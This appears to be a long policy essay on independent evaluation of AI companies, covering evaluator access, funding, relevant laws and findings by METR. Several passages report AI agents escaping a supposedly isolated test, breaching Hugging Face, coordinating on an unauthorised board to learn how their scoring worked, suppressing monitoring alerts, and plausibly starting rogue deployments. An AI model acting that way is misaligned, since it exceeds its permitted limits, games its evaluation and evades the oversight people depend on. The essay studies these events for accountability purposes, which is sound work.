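The right to report a refusal can give readers some evidence of misconduct. Suppose one in ten of the statements that Apollo wants to publish would reveal misconduct, and OpenAI declines to attest to 80% of these and to 20% of the harmless ones, because they contain trade secrets. Of every 100 statements, it then declines 8 that would reveal misconduct and 18 harmless ones. A reader who learns of a refusal should therefore raise her estimate that the statement would reveal misconduct from 10% to about 31%. If OpenAI declined 80% of the harmless statements too, she would learn nothing from a refusal about that particular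 statement, although so many refusals would look odd.

The restriction has a legitimate purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeat a rumour. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors, but say this must not give a company undue influence over the conclusions. Under Apollo's terms, a company that disputed an accurate account could keep it out of the report unless Apollo found independent proof. Such proof may not exist, because the employees who know most about misconduct may be describing a conversation that left no other trace.

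### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Altman had promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and critics argue that OpenAI's pilot falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Von Arx objects that a list of approved contacts makes employees much less likely to point out what evaluators have overlooked.

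Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, and that METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote.

Apollo has made its own case for giving evaluators an employee's level of access, so that they can obtain all the relevant data, logs and documents even when a developer is trying to hide something unfavourable. TecnoAndroid gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group. When a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, it may be safe, or the company may have trained it to pass that test. The results look the same in both cases, so an outsider can tell which explanation is right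 only by examining the training data.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to sensitive tools and models. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

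The dispute matters here because breaking a public commitment is itself misconduct. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the pilot and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI describes the pilot as a first phase, so later phases could still provide what Altman promised, though late. If the access stays as it is, OpenAI will have broken a public commitment about access for the people who are supposed to check its commitments.

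### Three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, between Altman's promise and the announcement of the pilot. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After their dismissal, the three said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced the pilot, Korbak called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

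Boise State Public Radio reports the dismissals without giving OpenAI's reasons. We can't tell from the order of events alone whether contact with evaluators played any part. A company may have an unrelated reason for dismissing someone who helps evaluators, or it may dismiss him for disclosing something without permission. In the second case, it would matter whether the rules allowed staff to answer an evaluator's questions without asking first.

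The dismissals affect evaluators even if they were fair, because the remaining employees have to guess what happened, and someone who thinks a frank conversation might get her fired will probably say little. Anthropic reduces that uncertainty by encouraging its staff to share information with METR, although no study has yet measured whether they take the invitation seriously. An approved list gives the people on it permission to talk but leads everyone else to think that talking may be risky.

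SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or specified people inside the company. That list does not include embedded evaluators, so an engineer who takes her concern to METR or Apollo may have less protection under this law than one who takes it to the attorney general.

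### Who pays the evaluators

METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to their models and free tokens for running them. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they may not, for example, own its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

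Evaluators who don't depend on company fees avoid the pressure that made private auditors lenient in Gujarat, but they still depend on being chosen. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who evaluates them. A company may not invite an evaluator back after a harsh report, even if the evaluator loses no income. For a research organisation, access to unreleased models may be worth more than a fee. Losing access to one company would matter less if every company had to admit some evaluator, because the evaluator could then work elsewhere.

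Goodfire's position is more commercial. Mowshowitz thinks its task looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire presumably values its independence, but it is still unusual for an independent assessor to assess a company that might buy it. Anthropic is working on a similar arrangement with Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns.

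Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot pick an auditor who will accept weaker terms. OpenAI has agreed different terms with each of its four assessors, which makes it hard for readers to tell whether a mild report reflects a safe model or restricted access. Another proposal is a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms. Its inspectors could repeat some of an evaluator's tests, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

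### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted these evaluators voluntarily. Both had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. OpenAI says it agreed in the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and that the pilot supports this commitment. The Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation and the government's goodwill but would not be fined. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The Accord is easier to satisfy than that promise, because an assessor can test a safety control without anything like an employee's access.

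California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks, though the law does not require them to use any. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An evaluator who shows that a developer's statement about these risks is false may therefore have found a breach of the law as well as a broken promise.

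Two other California bills dealt with auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

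Of these arrangements, the European Union's gives the strongest powers of inspection. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to show whether a company has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse, by up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

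Unlike METR and Apollo, these experts would not be appointed by the company. But they would judge whether the company had met its duties under the Act, which do not include every promise a chief executive makes. The EU's code of practice adds a milder requirement. Companies that choose to sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, generally agree to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models. There are exceptions if a model is about as safe as one already tested or if no qualified evaluator is available.

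Courts can sometimes obtain what an evaluator's contract keeps secret. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In such a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to hand over internal messages and can order its employees to testify under oath, whether or not the company has approved them as contacts for the evaluator.

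## What outside scrutiny of AI companies has found and what came out by other routes

Eleven days before California sued OpenAI, METR published two papers on Anthropic that drew on internal records the company had agreed to show it. One estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to. The other reviews what Anthropic told the public about the same subject in August. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the risks may grow faster than outsiders expect, but the companies hold most of the evidence on whether this is happening.

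### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews with employees, and Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, headcounts, staff surveys and records of spending on AI agents. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that the work began well before the embedded evaluations Anthropic later promised and is separate from them.

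METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

An outsider looking only at Anthropic's products could easily have missed this. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no other change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that much harder to believe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October.

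The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Much of the evidence also comes from well-specified tasks with easily graded answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that the findings may not carry over to more complex work.

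Most of the team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

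The interviews and surveys were hard to interpret. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may still fail.

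### What METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that other developers could use to speed up their own work. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

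His argument is reasonable, because competitors would want a method that speeds up AI research. But the redactions leave readers unable to tell how strong the missing evidence is. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its unpublished case is stronger than its published one. METR itself was more guarded, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. It also acknowledged, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full report without giving it to competitors.

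### The public report and the private one

METR's review of the August risk report bears more directly on Anthropic's honesty. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

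METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press story carried by NDTV.

The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess at the time, so METR had not caught the company inventing a number. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it, and so presented a likely outcome as a certain one.

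METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast does not by itself contradict the August statement. METR compared the present pace with the past, while Anthropic, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. For example, if the pace had risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be making the research only about 1.7 times as fast. The two estimates also refer to different months. The private report is therefore better evidence of understatement than the figure that most newspapers reported.

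METR also did not find that Anthropic had broken a rule or set out to deceive anyone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues carried out the investigation, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. She said it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of METR's findings and of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage such risks.

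An understatement here could become misconduct. Anthropic would have broken a public commitment if it had reached the threshold without taking a precaution it had promised to take at that point. A court might also find a statement materially misleading under California's SB 53. METR claimed neither. McCandlish said Anthropic's own analysis would cover where the company stands in relation to its policy.

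Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed that they differed. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR saw the private version because it was already at Anthropic for the other project.

### Earlier reviews of the companies' own reasoning

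In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in it that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, how coarse the possible answers were and how few people had answered. Even if 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model cannot do a certain job, as many as 14% of the whole staff might still think it can. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results.

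METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. Six months later, METR reported evidence of such an acceleration.

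The review seems to have had some effect on Anthropic. METR wrote a second version that accounted for planned changes, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly. A review like this can correct a miscounted survey or a weak argument only if the company describes its evidence in enough detail for someone to find the error.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published the same month, assessed the AI agents used internally by four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the month to 16 March 2026. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (which harmful actions they could carry out), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). METR used its own tests of the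 models, what the companies told it, and an exercise in which an embedded team probed for weaknesses. A member of Anthropic's staff had initiated that collaboration.

METR concluded that the four companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to shut down within months. METR was judging how dangerous the agents were, and did not claim that any of the companies had broken a rule.

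METR acknowledged that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw unannounced until it approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said it depends on good working relationships with them, and that this had affected both the terms of the pilot and smaller decisions.

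METR still stood by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final text, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability.

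According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test it was running.

Outside investigators arrived after that. On 26 August METR published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had no permission to use. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked, and less to steal the answers.

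That is much more than Hugging Face could have learned from its own servers, which would show an intrusion but not the discussions that led to it. But METR's investigation did not reveal the breach, and because it focused on the agents, it does not settle whether OpenAI's managers had ignored warnings or broken promises about how they would run such tests.

In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the Frontier Risk Report publicly warned that companies' internal agents might act without permission. It covered rogue deployments, not attacks on other businesses, so it did not predict the attack. But the warning has some bearing on whether OpenAI should have been more careful, which is now a question for a California court.

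### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. His office said the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not properly secured (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state has brought one claim under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance.

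Bonta's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told his office that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

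OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

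Pusateri's point about other laboratories somewhat weakens the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but not the claim that it misled people, which depends on what the company said and what it knew at the time. Misleading people would be misconduct in the ordinary sense, whereas an agent's escape might be an accident. If OpenAI's internal messages come out in court, they may show which description is right.

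Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. Besides the 80 losses of control, he cites its report in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI can reasonably complain that the state is using its candour against it, and other companies may respond by recording less or disclosing later. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations. His office served the company with an investigative subpoena in October, so OpenAI may not have volunteered everything it told the state.

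The civil penalty is unlikely to deter OpenAI unless the court finds a great many violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The court might count differently, for example by the number of people a misleading statement reached. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it works, either of which could cost the company far more.

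### How the cases came to light

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The disclosure came at least three months after the first of these tests and nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. OpenAI's trouble may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

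Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

The table lists these cases alongside METR's finding about the August report. Where the exact date of discovery is unclear, the table gives the latest possible date, marked "by".

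| Case | When it happened | Discovery | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | The victim, 16 July |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | The company, 30 July |
| OpenAI's models obtain data from Australian government websites (alleged) | June | By November | California's complaint, 16 November, if not earlier |
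| Gap in Anthropic's classifiers | Over eleven months | By August | The company, 14 August |
| OpenAI's internal agents suppress monitoring alerts | Before October | By early October | The company, early October |
| Anthropic's public report understates acceleration | 14 August | METR, between August and October | An outside evaluator, 5 November |

Hugging Face, an outsider that suffered an obvious loss, could report it without anyone's permission, much as a labourer can when he is underpaid. The gap in the classifiers had no such victim. A user whose dangerous question got past them had no reason to complain, and nobody else had any way of knowing.

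The companies themselves were the first to disclose three of the six cases. That is creditable, but a company can disclose only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took a week to notice that its agents had attacked another business. Companies can also choose when to disclose and how much to say. An outside evaluator revealed only one of the six cases, by comparing a public document with a private one. Nobody had lost anything obvious in that case, and Anthropic had shown no sign of planning to publish the comparison itself.

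### What so few cases can support

Six cases cannot show what share of misconduct each route detects, because nobody knows how many cases remain hidden. Even the known cases give a lopsided picture, because only a few of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state have become famous. Victims look like an important source of information, judging by the attack on Hugging Face. But if most of the 80 did no noticeable harm to anyone outside OpenAI, the company's own records would matter much more.

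The cases also mix failures of technology with possible misconduct. An agent's escape from a test is not itself a breach of the company's promises, though it may reveal one. In its published work so far, METR has found weak arguments, an understatement and dangerous behaviour by agents, but no proven breach of a rule by a company.

That is only weak evidence that the companies behaved well, because METR was mostly assessing how dangerous the models were or whether a particular argument held up. Suppose there was an even chance that a company was hiding a serious breach, and that an evaluator with some other task would notice such a breach one time in ten. A report that mentions no breach should lower a reader's estimate only from 50% to about 47%.

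It is even harder to tell whether outside scrutiny has deterred anything. A company may word its next risk report more carefully because METR will read the private version, and Anthropic's expected revisions after the May review suggest as much. But nobody assigned evaluators to companies at random. Anthropic invited METR, and a company with more to hide might not have. Researchers also have no similar group of unexamined companies to compare with, and most of the arrangements are less than a year old.

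The same selection effect makes it risky to rank the companies by how much criticism they receive. METR was able to criticise two of Anthropic's risk reports in detail because Anthropic let it see private versions or supporting material. A company that gives evaluators no access will receive no such criticism, just as American factories with incomplete injury logs looked safer than those that kept them properly. If customers, investors or prosecutors simply count the published faults, they will give companies a reason to show evaluators less.

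## Which misconduct by AI companies outsiders can be expected to detect

A handful of cases cannot show how much outsiders miss at AI companies. There is far more evidence on roads, factories and company accounts, and it supports a prediction if the comparison is fair. The argument goes like this:

1. In other fields, outside monitors have detected misconduct far more often when it left a trace, broke a clear standard and lay within their scope.
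2. Some misconduct by AI companies has all three features, and some lacks at least one.
3. AI companies are similar enough to the other organisations for the same pattern to hold.
4. Outsiders will therefore detect misconduct that has all three features more often than misconduct that doesn't.

The conclusion only ranks kinds of misconduct by how likely outsiders are to detect them. The argument would be right whether outsiders detected 60% of one kind and 5% of another, or 6% and 0.5%.

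### Whether the comparison is fair

It is fairly well established that monitors in other fields mainly detect misconduct that leaves traces. Fair Wear auditors, for example, recorded wage violations in most garment factories but violations of union rights in very few. The main weakness of this claim is that researchers also need traces to find misconduct, so they probably miss some of what monitors miss and overestimate how well monitoring works.

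Misconduct by AI companies is harder to sort by these features because the companies partly control them. An AI company writes its own safety promises, so it can promise "appropriate" safeguards instead of specific ones, whereas a Brazilian mayor could not rewrite procurement law before an audit. The company also negotiates what an evaluator can examine and decides how long to keep staff messages.

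AI companies are also harder to monitor than villages and factories, partly because their products change quickly, whereas a village road stays in place until engineers inspect it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If a company updates a model every two weeks, an evaluator who tests four versions a year sees about 15% of them.

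Few people are qualified to test AI models for safety, and they often have to hurry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release but received four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

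Outside monitors of AI companies also have to deal with trade secrecy, which was one reason Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. The Indonesian auditors did not have this problem, because they could announce how much gravel was missing without helping a competitor.

Most of these differences make all kinds of misconduct harder to detect, so the ranking of which kinds are easiest to detect stays much the same. Speed is a partial exception because it makes it much harder to establish how a replaced model behaved, but has much less effect on detecting misconduct recorded in a dated email, such as a manager ignoring a warning.

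Monitors have an advantage at AI companies because these companies do most of their work on computers, which record who started a training run, which data it used and when an alert went off. METR could reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had said to one another during the attack on Hugging Face because the messages still existed. Such records help only if the company keeps them and lets the evaluator search them directly.

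AI companies also attract unusual public attention. An employee who wants to report misconduct can easily find a journalist, and a published finding can damage an AI company's reputation more than a provincial factory's. But attention goes to dramatic events, such as AI agents breaking into another business, and a safety report with a missing appendix probably won't make headlines.

### New York's law on hiring software

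Governments already require outside audits of some technology, and the results are a closer comparison for AI companies than those from audits of village roads. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

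Auditors calculate a group's impact ratio by dividing the share of that group the tool selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

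The scope of the law is much less clear. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet any of these conditions. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, using tools outside its scope or using no such tools. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

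By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 published audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 42 of 100 women, and 12 of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's appears to be 0.84, but if those 40 applicants were all women, it would be 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8 in this way.

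In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

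Nobody has confirmed the 17 potential breaches. The 32 companies had at least published something, so the comparison provides no evidence about employers that had published no audit.

Complaints did not fill the gap. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy advises employers on the law, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It declined to find out why so few people complained, to look for breaches that nobody had reported, or to investigate all the breaches the comptroller had identified. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its methods were unlikely to find such evidence.

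A clear formula therefore achieved little when companies could decide that the law did not apply to them and the regulator seldom checked. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act defines the scope of audits better. The European Commission designates the largest platforms and search engines, and each must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. Auditors have a legal right to all relevant data. Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024.

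These audits find breaches. Compact (2026) reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second round, according to Google, the accounting firm EY found that Google's services complied with 331 of 352 obligations.

Auditors were much more cautious about vague duties. The Act requires platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections and public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing these risks. Only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative conclusion on these duties. Auditors can easily confirm that a risk assessment exists, but to call it inadequate they need a view of what it should contain.

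Many auditors avoided taking such a view. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes a contract in which EY and Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Where the Act requires a decision "without undue delay", EY used Facebook's own definition of 72 hours. EY also stated in its reports that it gave no opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, although these determine what hundreds of millions of people see.

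In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to methods that auditors took from finance, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These methods suit systems that don't change over time. They recommend creating simulated user accounts and recording what the platform shows those accounts, and they cite a study that did something similar with TikTok. In that study, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented, so an auditor who relied on its explanations would have been misled.

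X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its competitors. It reported that X had claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, in line with guidance from an industry group to which it belongs. Changing auditors is legal and can be healthy, but this change replaced a critical opinion with no opinion on those duties.

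This also makes trends in the results hard to interpret. KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits, calculates that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the first two rounds. Its three categories add up to 100% in both years, so the figures seem to leave out duties on which auditors withheld an opinion. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, a comparison by two European pro-democracy groups, reports no meaningful change in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate.

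Detection does not guarantee a remedy either. FTI has rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years in a row, but the site still refuses to introduce site-wide age verification, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

### Eight kinds of misconduct

The table applies the argument to eight kinds of misconduct by AI companies. The last column is a judgement based on the features of each kind, because nobody has measured how often outsiders detect them.

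| Misconduct | Evidence an outsider would need | Likeliest point of failure | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported test results | Raw outputs, the exact model and set-up, a list of every test run | The company leaves out unfavourable runs | Good if she can repeat the test |
| Breach of the company's own safety policy | The policy in force, what managers knew and when, what they did | Vague wording | Good for specific promises, poor for others |
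| Weak security | Permission to attempt a break-in, access logs | The test covers only part of the network on one occasion | Fair |
| Late incident reports | Alerts and messages that show when staff knew | The company decides the event need not be reported | Good once the incident is known |
| Undisclosed internal models | Records of training runs and computing power | She doesn't know what to ask for | Fair with full computing records, otherwise poor |
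| Selective evidence given to evaluators | A complete index of tests and documents | She cannot tell what is missing | Poor unless she can search for herself |
| Pressure on staff | Private interviews, early drafts of assessments | Staff are afraid to talk | Poor |
| Secret use of models by leaders | Logs that the leaders cannot alter | The leaders control the logs | Very poor |

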